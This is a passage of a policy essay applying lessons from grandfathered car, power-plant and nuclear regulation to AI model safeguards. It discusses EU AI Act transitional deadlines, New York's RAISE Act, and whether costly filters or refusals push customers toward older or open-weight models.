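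Car owners face a similar decision when something breaks. Suppose an old car would be worth $1,500 in working order and $300 as scrap. Its owner won't pay $1,300 for a repair that adds only $1,200 in value. If a new standard makes new cars more expensive, some buyers will look for used ones instead, which raises used-car prices. Once the old car would be worth $1,700 in working order, the repair adds $1,400 in value and is worth paying for.

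Stavins describes how Gruenspecht (1982) estimated the size of this effect for the American emissions standards for 1981 cars. Gruenspecht used data on how car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car. He found that the standards would reduce new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher over the first four years than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall from the start.

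The perverse effect was temporary, and by the sixth year emissions of all three pollutants were lower than they would have been without the standards. The study estimated that 1990 emissions would be 4.5 percent lower for carbon monoxide and 15 percent lower for hydrocarbons. These results are mostly projections, because the study came out only a year after the standards began.

Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars, and found that this would produce cleaner air than either the adopted standards or no standards. An AI provider could similarly offer a discount to customers who leave an old model.

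### Old power plants

In the 1970s, the United States required new power plants to install the best available pollution controls under a programme called New Source Review. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners made a major modification that increased emissions. Supporters expected emissions to fall as cleaner plants replaced the old ones.

Studies generally agree that the rule slowed this replacement. Stavins cites work by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), who found that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. The effect on pollution is less clear. Maloney and Brady (1988) concluded that delayed retirements had harmed the environment, but Nelson and colleagues mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. One possible reason is that new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient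 in the 1970s, so the old ones may not have been much dirtier.

Pollution controls can also change which plants a company uses from day to day. New coal plants had to run scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide but are expensive to operate. Stanton (1993) found that utilities responded by running their older plants more and the new, cleaner ones less.

The exemption also gave owners a reason not to improve old plants, because a big enough upgrade would end it. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that when the government enforced the rule more strictly, owners spent less on plants that risked losing their exemption, but there was no discernible effect on emissions. An early version of the study also found suggestive evidence that plants stayed open longer in areas with the strictest environmental rules.

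Fear of enforcement may have reduced emissions at some plants. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* estimates how likely the government was to sue each plant, based on its past emissions and investments. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell about 10 percent at plants whose estimated probability of being sued was one standard deviation higher. So the evidence is fairly strong that exemptions delay replacement, but mixed on whether they increase total pollution.

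### A cost test for existing reactors

American nuclear regulation deals with old equipment case by case. Under its backfit rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require a change to an existing reactor if the change would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. Owners must make changes that are necessary for adequate protection of the public regardless of cost. An old reactor therefore has no permanent exemption, but its owner doesn't have to adopt every improvement in new designs.

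A regulator could use a similar test for AI models. Over a model's whole life, the filter in the earlier example prevented harm worth 70 and cost 10 to run. Setting it up from scratch cost 15. It would pass the cost test as long as more than a quarter of the model's use remained, or until the model was two half-lives old. That is 12 weeks for a model with a six-week half-life and two years for one with a one-year half-life. If the developer could reuse most of an earlier filter and paid only 3 for setup, the filter would pass for about 26 weeks on the first model and a little over four years on the second.

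The regulator would also need time to do the analysis. If that took three months, a new filter for the six-week model would no longer be worth its cost by the end. A case-by-case test is therefore better suited to AI systems that people use for years, such as software in a government office, and is little use for open-weight models.

### The EU's deadline for older models

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Article 111 gives providers two more years for models already on the market, according to the current text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The "Omnibus" amendments of July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other parts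 of Article 111 but not this deadline.

The table compares the deadline with published retirement dates.

| Company | Models from before August 2, 2025 | Last retirement date | Time left until the EU deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All eight versions still in service when the rules began | June 15, 2026 | 13.5 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | December 1, 2026 | 8 months |
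| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and other main text models | January 14, 2027 | 6.5 months |

The first row comes from Anthropic's list and the last from OpenAI's. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that Google would automatically send requests for the two Gemini models to newer ones from December 1. By the deadline, none of the models in the table will still be on its developer's standard service for programmers.

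Some older models could remain available through other channels, such as Amazon's service. Open-weight models released before August 2025 will also still be in use, so the deadline matters most for models that their developers have the least power to change.

A few days' difference in release date could determine whether a developer got a grace period for a model. The identifier of Claude Opus 4.1 is dated August 5, 2025, three days after the rules began, so Anthropic had no grace period for it. Anthropic did have one for Claude Opus 4, which came out less than three months earlier, but retired that model more than a year before its deadline.

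The Omnibus gives providers much less time to meet a different duty, marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Providers of systems on the market before August 2, 2026 have until December 2. Of the 13 models on Anthropic's list that were in service on August 2, 11 were still in service four months later.

A four-month grace period covers about 87 percent of a model's remaining use if usage halves every six weeks, but only about 21 percent if it halves every year. A legislature that wants to protect most of a model's users therefore needs to know how quickly usage falls as well as when the model will be retired.

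No such exemption covers practices that the EU bans. From December 2, 2026, the EU prohibits providers from supplying AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The regulation suggests cleaning training data, training models to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. Providers can use built-in safeguards, added ones or both, so a provider could make an older hosted model comply by adding a filter.

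### High-risk systems that may never have to comply

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, education and access to essential services. Duties for these systems start on December 2, 2027, and duties for AI in products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. A system already on the market when its duties start is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design, but a system meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

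The exemption also covers copies sold after the start date. The European Union explains that a provider only has to put one unit on the market before that date, and can then keep selling the same type and model as long as the design doesn't change. Cuatrecasas interprets the text the same way in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company with a nearly finished recruitment system therefore has a reason to sell one copy before December 2027. The Omnibus postponed the start date from August 2026, which gives such companies 16 more months to do so.

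This resembles the exemption for old power plants and could discourage improvements in the same way. Suppose a company wants to replace the model in its recruitment system with a less biased one. If the replacement counts as a significant design change, the company has to bring the whole system into compliance, so it may keep the old model.

If the system depends on a hosted model that is retired after 12 to 15 months, the company will have to move to another model by early 2029. If it uses an open-weight model, the company can keep the same design for as long as it likes. The exemption is therefore worth more to companies that build on open-weight models, although there is no evidence yet that companies are choosing them for this reason.

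### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how far legislation can lag behind models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed amendments in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all available in June 2025, and all have retirement dates before the act takes effect.

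The act will still be useful, because many of its duties fall on the developer. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers must publish a framework describing their approach to catastrophic risk. A framework that a company publishes in January 2027 can also govern models it hasn't started training.

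The act also requires a report with details such as a model's release date and supported languages, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. Such a report is of little use for the next model. If Anthropic kept releasing a flagship every 26 days and had to report on each one, it would need to write about 14 reports a year but could keep using the same framework.

Duties on the developer's process last longer because much of the process carries over from one generation to the next. A requirement to test for dangerous abilities before release can apply to ten generations without any change, while a requirement to use a particular filter on a particular model stops mattering when customers leave that model. Even a general rule can contain details that become outdated. Better training methods may produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the act would not cover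 that model unless the legislature lowered the limit.

A developer could also follow its published framework and still release a badly protected model, or weaken the framework when a rival catches up, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Outside audits could help, and Illinois plans to require them from 2028. Anthropic could have retired every model it offers today by then, since it hasn't promised to keep any of them beyond November 9, 2027. An auditor could still check whether the company runs the tests it says it runs, who can stop a release, and whether anyone responds to alerts.

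### Do safeguards push customers towards older models?

If AI customers behaved like car buyers, expensive safeguards on new models would lead some to keep using old ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. It is easier to calculate how large the effect would have to be to cancel a safeguard's benefit.

Let *q* be the harm per use of a new model without the required safeguard, as a share of the old model's, and let *b* be the share of that harm that the safeguard prevents. Suppose everyone would have moved to the new model without the requirement, but a share *z* stays on the old one because of it. The requirement increases total harm if

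*z* > *bq* / [1 − (1 − *b*)*q*].

| Harm per use of the new model without the safeguard (old model = 100) | Share that the safeguard prevents | Share of customers who must stay behind for total harm to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | Can't happen |
| 50 | 60% | 38% |
| 50 | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 10% | 2.4% |

A requirement on new models is most likely to backfire when they are already much safer than old ones and the requirement adds little. Stavins gives the example of energy rules that required extra pollution controls on gas turbines that were already very clean. Swift (2000) estimated that removing a ton of pollution this way cost more than $25,000, or 25 to 75 times as much as at existing plants.

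The cost of filters probably doesn't drive many AI customers away. Anthropic's newest filter would add about 0.8 percent to the computing needed to run a model, far less than the 20 percent that OpenAI cut from Astra's price. Customers who left Claude Fable 5 for a cheaper model most often chose the newer Opus 5. Unlike used cars, old models often compete with new ones that are both better and cheaper.

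More expensive safeguards could have a larger effect, especially if they raise the price of every request. Many companies use dozens of models and can choose one for each task, much as utilities chose which power plant to run. If a monitor added 20 percent to the price of a new model, they might send routine work to an older one. A built-in safeguard is less likely to cause this because it adds almost nothing to the cost of each request.

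Refusals may matter more than price when users choose a model. A filter that refuses 0.05 percent of all requests could refuse a much larger share of a virologist's, and the virologist might switch to an open-weight model that answers. Open-weight models already handle most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but low prices could explain that just as well.

A provider or gateway could test this by using its own records to compare customers whose harmless requests a filter refused with similar customers who had no refusals. It could count how many in each group moved to an older or open-weight model over the next month. If the first group moved more often, that would show that the filter's benefit was smaller than it appeared from the provider's traffic alone.
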